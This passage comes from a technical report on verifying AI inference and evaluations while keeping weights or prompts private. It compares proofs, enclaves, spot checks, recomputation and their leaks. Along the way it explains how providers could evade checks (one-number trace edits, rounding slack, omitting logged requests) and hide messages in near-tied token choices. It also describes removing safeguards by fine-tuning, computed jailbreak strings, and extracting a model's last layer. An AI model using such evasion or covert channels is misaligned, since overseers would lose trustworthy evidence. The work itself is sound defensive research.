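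The short prompt also favours private inference. *Sable* calculates from zkLLM's published run with 13 billion weights that zkLLM takes 30.2 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per weight and token. The 369.7 seconds work out to more than 400 picoseconds per weight and token, so zkLLM appears to have a large fixed overhead that a longer text would spread over more tokens.

The provers of late 2026 are faster than both. By the same measure, SIGMA's 22.1 seconds come to about 24 picoseconds. *Sable* reports 0.56 picoseconds for FlashProve, counting only the weights each token uses, and 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds for its own proofs, which are not zero-knowledge. These provers ran on newer chips, but that is unlikely to explain a roughly 40-fold difference in speed.

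*Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) gives a slower figure for FlashProve, 58.8 seconds to prove one new token after a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Help Net Security's figures imply about 9 seconds, perhaps because they apply when the prover handles several requests together. Even 58.8 seconds works out to only 3.4 picoseconds, a seventh of SIGMA's figure. The gap grows for long answers, because SIGMA has to run the model again for every new token, while a prover can certify a finished text in one pass.

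So private inference is no longer a low-overhead substitute for a proof. But unlike these proofs, it hides the prompt from the provider. Parties who need that protection anyway can add the hidden tokens with little extra overhead.

### Maverick

For models with public weights, Merbaum and colleagues found a much faster way to hide a prompt and verify the result. In their system, Maverick (unrelated to Meta's model of the same name), the customer outsources the large matrix products to a server and computes everything else, including softmax, on their own machine.

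The customer has to check each product with less work than computing it would take. Freivalds' method saves no work when the server multiplies a matrix by a single vector, because the check takes as many steps as the multiplication. Maverick solves this by preparing a longer version of the matrix, in which any error shows up in many places.

Suppose a server multiplies the matrix with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8) by the vector (1, 2) and returns (17, 23). Anyone can add two rows to the matrix in advance: the first row plus the second, (12, 14), and the first plus twice the second, (19, 22). The customer extends the server's answer in the same way, to (17, 23, 40, 63), and checks one of the four entries at random. If it picks the last, it computes 19 × 1 + 22 × 2 = 63, which matches. If the server had sent (17, 24), the extended answer would be (17, 24, 41, 65), and three of the four entries would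 be wrong. One check catches any false answer with a probability of at least 3/4, and the chance that 20 checks all miss it is less than one in a trillion. For large matrices, the customer checks random combinations of a small number of rows, which takes far less work than computing the whole product.

To hide the prompt, the customer adds a random-looking mask to each vector before sending it, then subtracts the mask's effect from the returned product. Computing that effect from scratch would take as much work as the original product, so the customer builds each mask by combining a few columns of a public table whose products with the matrix are known in advance. The mask is safe as long as nobody can distinguish these combinations from random numbers, a standard assumption in cryptography.

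In the verification-only mode, a laptop without a separate graphics chip produced 7 to 15 checked tokens per second from Llama 4, a model with 400 billion weights that the laptop could not run itself. The server sees the prompt in this mode. The private mode hides the prompt but requires a round of messages for every matrix product, so the customer needs a very fast connection to the server. Merbaum and colleagues therefore tested the private mode within a data centre, with a trusted chip passing work to an untrusted one. For a model with 72 billion weights, the trusted chip spent 19 to 27 milliseconds on each token, not counting the time needed to prepare the masks.

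Maverick achieves this speed by not keeping the weights secret. The customer needs the public matrices to prepare the checks, and runs part of the model locally. An evaluator could use Maverick to hide questions from a company that hosts an open model, but not to test a developer's secret model. MOSAIC, a similar system, also hides the model from the untrusted chips, but it does not verify their results and adds noise to the outputs. An evaluator who wants to test a secret model without relying on trusted hardware still needs one of the slower protocols, plus the overhead of protection against cheating and the commitment check.

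## What do cheaper methods give up?

Even the fastest full proofs take many times as much computing time as running the model, and private tests with secure computation are slower still. Other methods add far less overhead, but they rely on a chip that its manufacturer vouches for, on random checks that can miss a false answer, or on someone repeating the computation. An evaluator who uses them has to trust more people or accept weaker evidence.

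### Measurement, attestation and key release

In a trusted execution environment, often called an enclave, the hardware isolates the memory and switches off debugging tools, so even someone who controls the operating system can't look inside. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic, describes how to run a language model this way. The design assumes that the model's owner, the customer, and the cloud company that owns the machines don't trust each other.

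The cloud company stores the weights in encrypted form, and the enclave starts without the key. It gets the key as follows:

1. While the machine starts, a security chip hashes each piece of software, from the first boot program to the code in the enclave. These hashes are the measurements.
2. The enclave creates a new pair of keys, one public and one private. The hardware signs a document that contains the measurements and the public key. This document is the attestation.
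3. The model owner's key server checks the signature and compares the measurements with those of the approved code.
4. If they match, the server encrypts the key for the weights with the enclave's public key and sends it over. Only the enclave has the private key that opens it.

A customer can check the same attestation and then encrypt a prompt so that only the enclave can read it.

The security chip chains the measurements together by hashing each previous value with the next piece of software, so changing one character in any piece changes the final value. A malicious program that loads later can't restore the expected value, because it would have to find an input that produces a given hash.

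### What an attestation leaves open

A measurement identifies a program but doesn't show what the program does. Someone still has to read the source code to check that it doesn't leak the weights or the prompts, and confirm that the measured program was built from that code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a reproducible build, in which each party compiles the source code itself and gets exactly the same file. If only one party builds the program, the others can't rule out that the builder added something.

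The program in the enclave is usually a loader that works with many models and doesn't contain their weights. An attestation of the loader would therefore look the same for the March model and for a cheaper one. To tell them apart, the evaluator needs a loader that also hashes the decrypted weights and puts the hash in the signed document. Hashing 7 billion weights takes an ordinary processor less than a minute.

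Companies differ in how much of their code outsiders can inspect. *OpenPcc* (2026), which proposes an open system of this kind, considers Apple's Private Cloud Compute the state of the art, and Apple already uses it to serve customers. Google's Private AI Compute is harder to verify because Google has published neither the source code nor the compiled program. *OpenPcc* also notes that Anthropic's paper gives only an overview, without a deployable version.

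Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) gives what the company calls an early sketch of its plans. A small trusted loader would decrypt the data, while most of the server software would stay outside the loader and could change often. The loader would run only programs signed by Anthropic's own build server, which accepts code after several engineers have reviewed it. This protects the weights against intruders, but an outside evaluator would still have to trust Anthropic's signature. Anthropic says it is also exploring versions in which other parties check the code and run their own key servers. Those versions would be more useful to an evaluator.

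### Secret tests inside an enclave

An enclave can also run the private test that takes so long with secure computation. The developer encrypts the weights and the evaluator encrypts the questions. Each runs a key server that releases its key only to a test program both sides have inspected. The program marks the answers, and the enclave signs the score together with hashes of the weights and the questions. The evaluator never sees the weights, and the developer never sees the questions. Attestable Audits, a prototype that Christoph Schnabl and colleagues presented in 2025, runs safety tests of a Llama 3.1 model this way. At the *AViD Workshop 2026*, Koen van der Veen of the non-profit OpenMined discussed ways to test secret models on secret questions, which could include classified material.

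With this method, a test that would take SIGMA six hours would take only 5 to 10% longer than an ordinary run. The method could also show customers that every reply went through a particular safety filter, as long as the filter is part of the measured code.

According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, current enclaves are typically impractical for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. Such a model must be spread across many graphics chips, and the connections between them need protection too. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave those connections out of their design. Some chips, such as Nvidia's H100, have built-in support for enclaves, and Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) explored private chat on such chips. Engineers can attach a chip without this support to an enclave on the main processor, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this is not fully secure because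 the data travel to the chip unencrypted.

### When the hardware fails

An attestation can be trusted only if the signing key in the hardware stays secret. Someone who extracts the key can sign an attestation for a program that never ran, and the evaluator can't tell it from a real one.

In 2025, several research teams showed that an attacker with physical access to a server could tap the connection between the processor and its memory and recover secret keys, in some cases including those used to sign attestations. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not meant to protect against physical attacks of this kind. Pattern Labs and Anthropic quote a definition from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, under which the technology should make it uneconomical, but not necessarily impossible, for the owner of a machine to read the enclave's data.

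Whether this is good enough depends on who controls the machines. A criminal on the internet would find it difficult to tap the memory of a server in a guarded building, but a developer who owns the building could do it much more easily, and the developer is the party the evaluator wants to check. If the parties rent machines from a cloud company instead, both have to trust that company not to open them or let anyone else do so. *AViD Workshop 2026* suggests enclosures that prevent tampering or at least record it. It also warns that attestations alone are probably insufficient when a hostile state controls the data centre.

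Software can fail too. If the key server still accepts the measurements of an old enclave program with a known flaw, an attacker can start that version, let it receive the key, and use the flaw to steal the weights. If the cloud company runs the key server, an intruder who takes over the model owner's administrator account can also edit the rules and request the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore describe an option in which the key never leaves the enclave, although this is harder to build.

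### Committing to the computation and opening a few numbers

Spot checks can also be applied within a single answer. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, call the list of all intermediate numbers in a run its trace. Their protocol checks a tiny part of it:

1. The developer commits to the weights once, using a Merkle tree.
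2. For each question, the developer runs the model, commits to the trace and sends the answer.
3. The evaluator picks one of the output numbers at random. The developer opens it, along with all the numbers and weights that went into it, and the evaluator repeats the calculation.
4. The evaluator picks one of those earlier numbers at random and checks it in the same way. They continue until they reach the input.

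Checking unconnected numbers would be less effective than checking a path from the output to the input. Anchuri and colleagues found that two models often differ very little in their early layers, so many checks of unconnected numbers would pass even if the answer came from the wrong model. A path includes every layer and ends at the question, which the evaluator already knows.

They compared the protocol with zkLLM on the same computer, using Llama-2-7B. The size of zkLLM's proof comes from its original paper.

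| | zkLLM | Random path |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's time | 388.3 s | 5.8 ms to commit, plus about 0.007 ms per opening |
| Size of the proof | 183 KB | about 3.4 MB |
| Evaluator's time | 2.36 s | 12.44 ms |

The commitment takes about a 67,000th of zkLLM's time, but the resulting evidence is much weaker.

### The separability assumption

A valid zkLLM proof covers every number in the computation, while a random path covers very few, so it catches a false answer only if the error has spread widely through the trace. Anchuri and colleagues assume that two models with clearly different outputs also have clearly different traces, and that a random path will show the difference. They prove that, if both assumptions hold, the protocol catches a developer who runs another model and honestly commits to that model's trace.

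The evidence for the assumption comes from experiments. One compared the chat and base versions of Llama-2-7B on 25 short texts. The average difference was about 0.013 in the first block and 0.267 in the last, and the paths distinguished the two models. Another experiment used two image classifiers, one trained on dogs and cats and the other on dogs and squirrels. Both recognised dogs well, but none of 176,100 random paths had an average difference below 0.070.

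Anchuri and colleagues also tried to forge traces. In their largest attack on the Llama model, they searched for intermediate numbers that would fit the committed weights and still give the wanted output. They checked about 3.5 million paths, and the smallest difference was 0.373, far from the zero a forger needs. These attacks failed, but a cleverer one might succeed. Quantised models also need more study, since a cheat could hide changes among the rounding errors.

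A developer who wants to falsify one particular answer has an easier way to cheat. If a late layer has 4,096 numbers, the developer can change one and compute everything after it honestly. Only one calculation in the trace is then wrong, and a random path has a 1 in 4,096 chance of including it. The evaluator would need about 12,300 paths to catch it 95% of the time, and at 3.4 MB each, the openings would total about 42 GB. Anchuri and colleagues leave protecting language models against such attacks as an open problem.

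This attack doesn't save the developer money, because it requires running almost all of the genuine model. Like other spot checks, the protocol is therefore more useful against sellers who want to cut costs than against someone who wants to give a particular false answer.

It also reveals some of the weights. Each check opens one column of a weight matrix, which holds all the weights that feed into one number. If a matrix has 4,096 columns and each audit opens one at random, someone who keeps the openings from 10,000 audits will have seen about 91% of the columns. Anchuri and colleagues suggest hiding the opened numbers with a zero-knowledge proof that covers only the path. They expect this to be faster than proving the whole model, but they haven't built it.

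### Proving a few parts in full

*Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) combines random checks with the proof methods of DeepProve. It divides the model into chunks of roughly half a layer, and the developer commits to the numbers that pass from each chunk to the next. The verifier then picks some chunks at random, and the developer proves the whole computation inside them. The verifier always includes the first and last chunks, to tie the proof to the question and the answer.

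For Llama-2-70B, which has 163 chunks, they proved these two chunks and three random ones. This took 1,259 seconds on a machine with 2 TB of memory. The proof was 4.34 MiB, and the verifier checked it in 46.3 seconds without the weights. A single false chunk among the other 161 has only a 3 in 161 (1.9%) chance of being sampled. If the developer cheated in the same way every time, the verifier would need 160 audits for a 95% chance of catching it, which would take about 56 hours of proving.

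A developer who replaces the whole model is much more likely to be caught, because almost every chunk then fails to match the committed weights. Even if only half of the chunks were false, a random sample of three would include at least one false chunk about 88% of the time.

The verifier has to choose the sample after the developer has committed. Deriving the choice from a hash, as full proofs do, is unsafe here because each attempt to cheat has a large chance of success when the sample is small. If 8 of the 161 chunks are false and the sample contains 20, about a third of all samples miss every false chunk, so a dishonest developer needs about three attempts to get such a sample. On GPT-2, Lim and Yong measured 12.5 milliseconds per attempt. They therefore want the verifier or a public source of randomness to determine the sample, and they would accept only one commitment per request.

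Proving time depends more on the number of weights than on the length of the text. On TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, doubling the text from 8 to 16 tokens raised the proving time only from 94.8 to 99.0 seconds. A provider can therefore save time by putting several requests into one proof. Twelve requests took 181.9 seconds together, less than a sixth of the time for twelve separate proofs. But all twelve share one random sample, so a false chunk that the sample misses goes unchecked in every request.

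Lim and Yong don't claim that their proofs are zero-knowledge, so the proofs may reveal something about the weights. They also used test parameters, whose creator could forge proofs. Like FlashProve's proofs, theirs cover an integer version of the model. In the TinyLlama test, this version's most likely token matched the floating-point model's at about 85% of positions.

### Faster checks for open models

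If the weights are public, the verifier can prepare for an audit. *CommitLLM* uses this to make checking very fast. The Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems (2026) at the University of Buenos Aires developed the protocol with the software company LambdaClass and announced it in April.

The provider runs the model as usual and gives the customer a short receipt that commits to the computation. In an audit, the provider opens the parts the customer requests. The customer checks the large matrix products with Freivalds' method and does most of the computation for these checks in advance.

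In the Maverick example, anyone could add the first row, (5, 6), to twice the second, (7, 8), and use the result, (19, 22), to check the server's answer, (17, 23). CommitLLM's verifier prepares its checks the same way but keeps the multipliers, here 1 and 2, secret. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, each check takes 8,192 multiplications instead of the 16.8 million needed to recompute the product.

A provider who knew the secret vector could send the false result (15, 24), which would also pass, because 15 + 2 × 24 equals 17 + 2 × 23. Since only the verifier knows the vector, a third party has to trust the verifier or prepare its own secret vector. Anyone can check a zero-knowledge proof like FlashProve's without a secret.

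Recording the data for an audit slows the model by 12 to 14%, not counting the time needed to complete the commitment. For Llama 70B, a routine audit of ten layers takes the verifier about 1.3 milliseconds per token, and an audit of all layers takes about 10 milliseconds for one token. CommitLLM can't check attention exactly, because the provider's chip rounds differently from the verifier's processor. In tests with two smaller models, the eight-bit results differed by at most 9 units on texts of more than 1,000 tokens, and over 99.8% were within one unit. The verifier has to tolerate such differences, so a dishonest provider could hide changes of the same size.

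### Recording less and choosing when to audit

Other systems keep a much smaller record. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal numbers down into recurring patterns. For each request, the provider commits to a 224-byte summary of these patterns. The commitment adds 18.5% to the running time for a single request, but at most 2.1% when the server handles 32 together. The check is statistical, so it gives weaker assurance than a proof.

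*IMMACULATE* (2026) requires proofs only for the requests that an auditor selects. The provider commits to a secret model and, for every request, to the scores behind each choice of token. These scores take up about 1 KB per token, or 1 TB a day for a service that generates a billion tokens daily. The auditor poses as an ordinary customer, then reveals its identity and demands a proof after receiving the answer. As long as the auditor's requests look ordinary, the provider can't recognise them in time to send them to a better model.

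### Running the model again

The most direct check is to repeat the computation and compare the results. The provider keeps a committed log of prompts, replies and settings, and a trusted party reruns a random sample of the requests. Rerunning 1% of them takes less than 1% of the original computing time, because a model can process a finished reply faster than it can generate one.

Unfortunately, two honest runs can give different results, because graphics chips don't always add numbers in the same order and so round differently.

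Mixture-of-experts models can make such differences much larger. If one expert scores 0.5001 and another 0.4999, a small rounding difference can reverse their order and send the token through a different expert's weights.

Engineers can fix the order of the additions, which slows a server by about 20%. The trusted party then needs software that adds in the same order, and probably the same type of chip. Alternatively, it can accept small differences in the scores. In tests by Pal and colleagues, honest reruns differed far less than altered models did, so a limit between the two could work. But a provider could then choose freely between tokens with almost equal scores. If one token in 50 offers such a choice, a 1,000-token reply could carry a hidden message of 20 bits.

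At the AViD workshop, Roy Rinberg of Harvard University presented a prototype that deals with these variations. Anjay Friedman of the research organisation RAND discussed how to keep a secure and complete log. Without such a log, a provider could hide the requests it doesn't want anyone to repeat.

### Who gets the weights?

Whoever repeats the computation needs the weights. If the evaluator owns the machines, it can be sure which program they ran, but the developer has to hand over the weights it wanted to keep secret. The two sides could limit the risk by restricting the speed of the machines' connection to the outside. At 1,000 bits per second, copying a trillion one-byte weights would take more than 250 years. But copying a 30 KB description of a new training method would take only four minutes, and customers' prompts are also short enough to leak quickly.

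If the developer owns the machines, the weights stay safe, but the evaluator has to trust results from hardware it doesn't control. An enclave is a compromise between protecting the weights and giving the evaluator results it can trust. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces* describes AFTUNE, a system that records traces during fine-tuning and inference and reruns parts of both inside an enclave, with an overhead of 14 to 83%. Using an enclave brings back the need to trust its manufacturer.

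Anchuri and colleagues describe another option, in which two servers run the model and at least one of them must be honest. If their answers differ, the servers compare commitments to their traces, first at the halfway point and then at the middle of the half where the disagreement begins, and so on. After 20 rounds, this narrows a million steps down to one, and the verifier checks only that step. Both servers need the weights, and they must round numbers in exactly the same way, or two honest servers could disagree.

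### Combining the methods

*AViD Workshop 2026* concludes that good evidence about AI systems will probably require several methods with different trust assumptions. For example, a provider could run every request in an enclave and also produce zero-knowledge proofs for a few requests chosen at random. Someone with a stolen signing key could forge the enclave's attestations but not the proofs.

Suppose a cheating provider has a 10% chance of deceiving the enclave and a 5% chance of escaping the proofs. If the two are independent, its chance of doing both is 0.5%. But if both methods rely on the provider's own log of requests, the provider can defeat both by leaving an answer out of the log. A second method helps the evaluator most when it doesn't depend on the same people, machines or records as the first.

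The table compares the main methods. Their overheads are measured against different ordinary runs and for different kinds of work, so they are only a rough guide.

| Method | What the verifier has to trust | Are the weights secret? | Overhead or time | Largest model shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof of inference (FlashProve) | the cryptography and the verifier program | yes, but not the architecture | about 72 times the time for reading | 400 billion weights, 17 billion used per token |
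| Proof of fine-tuning (VeriLoRA) | the cryptography and the circuit | yes | about 1,000 times | 13 billion |
| Secure computation (SIGMA) | the dealer, and that both parties follow the protocol | yes | 22 to 38 s per token | 13 billion |
| Trusted execution environment | the manufacturer, the audited code and whoever can touch the machine | yes, unless the hardware fails | 5 to 10% | impractical for several terabytes of weights |
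| Random path (Anchuri and colleagues) | the separability assumption | no, each audit reveals some | 5.8 ms to commit | 7 billion |
| Proofs of random chunks (Lim and Yong) | the cryptography, the setup and an unpredictable sample | not guaranteed | 1,259 s for 5 of 163 chunks | 70 billion |
| CommitLLM (LambdaClass) | its own secret vectors and a tolerance for attention | no, they are public | 12 to 14%, plus completing the commitment | 70 billion, but attention tested only up to 8 billion |
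| Outsourced matrix products (Maverick, by Merbaum and colleagues) | its own computer and the prepared checks | no, they are public | 7 to 15 tokens per second on a laptop | 400 billion |
| Recomputation | whoever runs the second set of machines | not from that party | the share repeated, plus about 20% for identical results | any model those machines can run |

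## What can still leak, and is that safer than showing everything?

A developer could avoid the extra work of proofs and private tests by giving the evaluator the weights, the code and the training data. The evaluator could then run any test it liked, but the developer could never be sure of getting every copy back. Selective disclosure means proving chosen facts and keeping the rest secret. The developer doesn't hand over the model, but the proved facts, the model's answers, and the size and timing of the proofs still reveal some information.

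### What full transparency exposes

Anyone who has the weights can run the model without paying to train it. According to *ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025), this commercial value is why owners treat their weights as trade secrets, even as demand for transparency grows. The code reveals the architecture and the training methods. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size and architecture, the hardware, and how it built the dataset. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) notes that companies justify this secrecy on grounds of both competition and safety, because a model is easier to attack when more is known about it.

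Someone with the weights can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards. In 2023, Pranav Gade and colleagues reported doing this to Llama 2-Chat, an open model from Meta with 13 billion weights, for less than $200. The model kept its general abilities.

The weights also help attackers find inputs that make a model fail, because attackers can use them to calculate which small changes to a prompt make a forbidden answer more likely. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues used open models to compute strings of characters that made those models comply with harmful requests. Some of the strings also worked on closed models such as ChatGPT, so a developer who hides its weights is still exposed to attacks developed on similar open models.

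Handing over the training data exposes everyone whose records are in it. Withholding the data doesn't fully protect them, since models memorise some of their training data. In 2021, Carlini and other researchers recovered 604 memorised passages from GPT-2's outputs, some containing names, phone numbers and email addresses. A government that had trained a model on classified documents would face the same problem with state secrets, though public evidence of such cases is hard to find.

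### What openness makes possible

An evaluator with the weights can investigate questions that nobody thought of in advance. Suppose researchers discover that a certain phrase switches off the safeguards of a similar model. The evaluator can try the phrase the same day and look inside the network for the cause. If it had only proofs, it would have to write a precise statement and ask the developer to prove it, and the developer could refuse.

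Open weights also let outsiders work without permission. Carlini and colleagues tested five of OpenAI's models because these were the only commercial models for which they could get advance permission, and OpenAI asked them not to publish the sizes they had found for two of the models. FlashProve and zkLLM could be tested on Meta's models because Meta had published the weights.

Goldwasser and colleagues showed that, in certain simple networks, a backdoor can remain undetected even when a tester has full access to the weights and the training data.

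A developer can also show the weights to one trusted evaluator instead of the public. The evaluator gets most of the benefits of openness, but its computers become a second place from which someone could steal the model.

### What zero knowledge covers

Zero knowledge is a guarantee about the proof. The simulator from the first section must produce a convincing record from the statement, without the secret. In the usual setting, which *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) describes, the statement consists of the model's architecture, the prompt, the answer and the commitment to the weights. The verifier therefore learns nothing from the proof that it could not have worked out from those four things.

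Even a perfect zero-knowledge proof doesn't limit what the verifier can learn from the model's answer. If the model repeats a patient's phone number, the verifier sees the number, and the proof confirms that it came from the committed model.

The guarantee also doesn't cover the prover's machines, which hold the weights in readable form. An intruder can copy the weights from these machines without looking at any proof. Anthropic treats the security of weights on its servers as a separate problem, and is developing the trusted loaders described in the last section to address it. A developer that hired another company to make its proofs would normally have to give that company the weights.

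Some systems don't guarantee zero knowledge. *Sable* lists it as future work, so its proofs might reveal something about the weights even though they are valid. Other systems' claims are too strong. *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, from the proof-system company Succinct, describes a check of one of the company's own protocols in the proof language Lean. Succinct had claimed perfect zero knowledge, which means that simulated records follow exactly the same distribution as real ones. The check showed that the distributions were only extremely close, and only for a verifier who follows the rules. The first difference hardly matters in practice, but the second could matter if the verifier is dishonest.

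The underlying cryptography may also have flaws. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that its model Claude had found programming errors in several major cryptographic libraries, and later mathematical flaws in some algorithms. A developer can replace a faulty program, but it can't recall the proofs it has already published. Some kinds of proof hide the secret even from someone with unlimited computing power, but others could reveal it to someone who breaks the algorithm years later.

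### Finding a secret score in ten questions

Suppose a developer's model scores 940 on a test with 1,023 questions. The developer wants to keep the score secret but is willing to prove whether it is above any number t that the evaluator names.

| Question | Is the score above | Proved answer | Remaining range | Possible scores left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 511? | yes | 512 to 1,023 | 512 |
| 2 | 767? | yes | 768 to 1,023 | 256 |
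| 3 | 895? | yes | 896 to 1,023 | 128 |
| 4 | 959? | no | 896 to 959 | 64 |
| 5 | 927? | yes | 928 to 959 | 32 |
| 6 | 943? | no | 928 to 943 | 16 |
| 7 | 935? | yes | 936 to 943 | 8 |
| 8 | 939? | yes | 940 to 943 | 4 |
| 9 | 941? | no | 940 to 941 | 2 |
| 10 | 940? | no | 940 | 1 |

Each proof can be perfectly zero-knowledge, revealing only whether its own statement is true, but the evaluator still learns the score by combining the answers. The developer gains little by proving only the favourable statements, because an evaluator who knows that the developer always proves true claims can infer that a refused claim is false.

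A set of q yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2^q possibilities. A model with 7 billion 16-bit weights contains 112 billion bits, so nobody could copy it this way with a reasonable number of questions. But a single answer can reveal a small secret, such as whether one person's medical record is in the training data.

Statements that are harmless on their own can also reveal a secret when someone compares them. Suppose the developer proves that 41 of the 1,000 patients in its data have a disease. One patient then withdraws, and the developer proves that 40 of the remaining 999 have it. Anyone who sees both results and knows who withdrew can work out that this patient has the disease.

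Systems such as ZkAudit let outsiders propose any function of the data and weights. An outsider could propose a function that outputs the first thousand weights, and the developer could prove that the output is correct. Someone therefore has to review each proposed function and compare it with the earlier ones.

### How answers reveal part of the model

Carlini and colleagues showed in 2024 that ordinary customers could recover exact information about a commercial language model by asking it questions. Their attack exploited the model's last step, which multiplies a row of internal numbers by a large weight matrix to score every token in the vocabulary.

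Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three tokens, one internal number, and last weights of 2, 1 and 3. If the internal number is 2, the scores are 4, 2 and 6. If it is 5, they are 10, 5 and 15. The scores are always in the ratio 2 : 1 : 3, so a customer who sees them learns the weights up to a common factor. With two internal numbers, every score list is a mixture of two fixed lists, so once a customer has two independent score lists, any other is a combination of them. A customer can find the model's width, which is how many internal numbers it has, by collecting score lists until every new one is a combination of earlier ones. For the open model Pythia-1.4B, this happened at 2,048 lists, which matches its true width.

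OpenAI's service returned log probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it let customers add a bonus to the scores of tokens they chose. The attack gave four tokens a large bonus, which pushed them into the top five alongside a reference token. Subtracting the bonus gave the four tokens' scores relative to the reference, and the attack then moved on to the next four. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, recovering one full list of scores this way takes about 25,000 requests.

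| OpenAI model | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| ada | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that the widths were right. Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layers of ada and babbage with very small errors, apart from an ambiguity like that of the common factor above, and then deleted their copies. They did not recover the last layers of the gpt-3.5 models because they wanted to protect the weights.

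Hiding the log probabilities makes the attack take more requests but doesn't stop it. As long as customers can add bonuses, they can find a token's score by adjusting its bonus until the token just becomes the most likely one. This is the same halving search as in the ten questions, and the best version needed 3.7 requests per score.

OpenAI and Google changed their services after the researchers warned them. Matthew Finlayson and colleagues had found the same weakness independently, which suggests that it would not have stayed secret for long even if the researchers had kept quiet. Several providers withhold log probabilities, which helps protect the last layer. This also makes proofs more useful, because outsiders lose some of their best evidence for detecting a swapped model.

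The attack recovers one layer, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend it to the others. A competitor can still train a new model to imitate the answers, which copies much of the behaviour without recovering any weights. Zero-knowledge proofs don't make either attack harder. If anything, they help the attacker, who can use them to check that every answer it collects came from the model it wants to copy.

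### Architecture and the shape of a proof

Like FlashProve, many systems hide the weights but reveal the architecture, which may itself be valuable, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*.

Even if the developer doesn't publish the architecture, the total size of the proofs may reveal the number of layers. *NanoZK* produces two proofs for each layer, one for each half. Each is about 3.5 KB whatever the model's width, and the pair is about 6.9 KB. Dividing a complete proof of 83 KB by 6.9 gives 12, the number of layers in GPT-2. *NanoZK* concludes from the constant size of each proof that proof size reveals nothing about the architecture beyond what the provider has disclosed, but the total size still depends on the number of layers.

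Timing can also reveal the width. In the *NanoZK* measurements, proving the attention part took 22 seconds at width 64, 93 seconds at 128 and 184 seconds at 256. Checking that part took 0.37, 1.75 and 3.40 seconds, so a verifier could notice the difference on its own computer.

The training proposal by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also reveals the model's number of layers and approximate size. They consider this acceptable because regulators would already require developers to disclose both.

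The running total of arithmetic operations, which is public in that proposal, could reveal the size more precisely. Training takes about six operations per weight and token. If the total rises by 3.9 × 10^19 per step and an observer knows that each step uses 16 million tokens, the model has about

3.9 × 10^19 / (6 × 16,000,000) ≈ 406 billion weights.

The developer could instead keep the total in a commitment and prove only that it stays below the limit.

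### What proving time can reveal

Anthropic warns that the prover's ordinary optimisations might make proving time leak information about the weights. For example, a prover that skips zeros finishes earlier if more of the numbers are zero. Lookup tables can also affect proving time, because a processor reads a recently used entry faster than other entries.

Researchers have found such differences in proofs for private payments. Zellic's *Timing side channel in Groth16 proof generation*, part of a security review of the payment network Penumbra, reports that the time to generate a proof differed by about 6 milliseconds, out of roughly 340, depending on whether the hidden amount was zero. Zellic rated the finding as informational and its likelihood as low. According to *Cache Timing Leakages in Zero-Knowledge Protocols* (2025), Tramèr, Boneh and Paterson used timing differences in 2020 to identify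 the secret recipient of a payment in the private cryptocurrencies Zcash and Monero.

If random internet delays cause a typical error of 60 milliseconds, averaging 10,000 measurements reduces it to 0.6, which is small enough to detect a difference of 6 milliseconds. A payment happens once, but a model uses the same weights for every request, so an observer can collect as many measurements as the provider allows. Those measurements may reveal a general feature of the weights, such as how many are zero. The payment cases don't show that anyone could reconstruct billions of weights this way, and Anthropic describes its own concern only as a possibility.

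Packet sizes have leaked information about chatbot replies even though the encryption worked. Cloudflare's *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products* describes an attack by researchers at Ben Gurion University on services that send each token as soon as the model generates it. In one example, the encrypted packet containing "Port" was 95 bytes and the one containing "ug" was 93. Every packet included the same 91 bytes of packaging, so an eavesdropper could subtract 91 to get the length of each token. The researchers trained language models to guess the text from these lengths, and claimed that under ideal conditions they could reconstruct 29% of the replies and infer the topic of 55%.

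### When the missing proof is the leak

A provider may sometimes be unable to make a proof for an honest answer, as FlashProve's test with ordinary replies showed. Whether the proof fails depends on the model's hidden numbers, so a failure reveals something about them. Suppose an observer knows that a provider uses one of two models, and that proofs fail for 1% of the first model's replies and 3% of the second's. After 1,000 requests, the observer would expect about 10 failures from the first model or 30 from the second, and could easily tell which one the provider was using.

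*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) argues that any failure rate of this kind above zero eventually lets someone tell models apart. Its design proves the floating-point computation itself and allows for the rounding errors an honest server would make. It aims for at most one failure per million answers. In tests with five models, roughly 3.8 million pieces of honestly performed computation all stayed within the allowed error.

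This protection weakens the proved statement. The system checks a random sample of the computation, and at its default settings a provider could skip almost half the work and still pass. Nobody has yet constructed the simulator needed to show that the fastest version is zero-knowledge.

Song also specifies what a verifier may still see: the request and answer, the numbers of visible and hidden reasoning tokens, how often the server reused stored results, upper limits on the model's size, and when the provider updates the model. Even the date of an update could help a competitor.

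### Limiting questions and blurring answers

The simplest defence against repeated questions is a fixed limit on how many can be asked. After three questions in the example, 128 scores would still be possible. The limit has to apply to all evaluators together, because ten people who may each ask one question can pool their answers and find the exact score. Questions about similar earlier versions of the model also have to count towards the limit. However, an evaluator may run out of questions just when it discovers a new reason for concern.

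The developer can also fix coarse thresholds in advance. If it answers only for multiples of 100, the evaluator might learn that a score is between 901 and 1,000, but can't narrow that range by asking more questions. This suits a legal limit, because a regulator needs to know only whether a model is above or below it. But the evaluator can't tell which of two good models is better if they score 905 and 995, because both scores fall in the same band.

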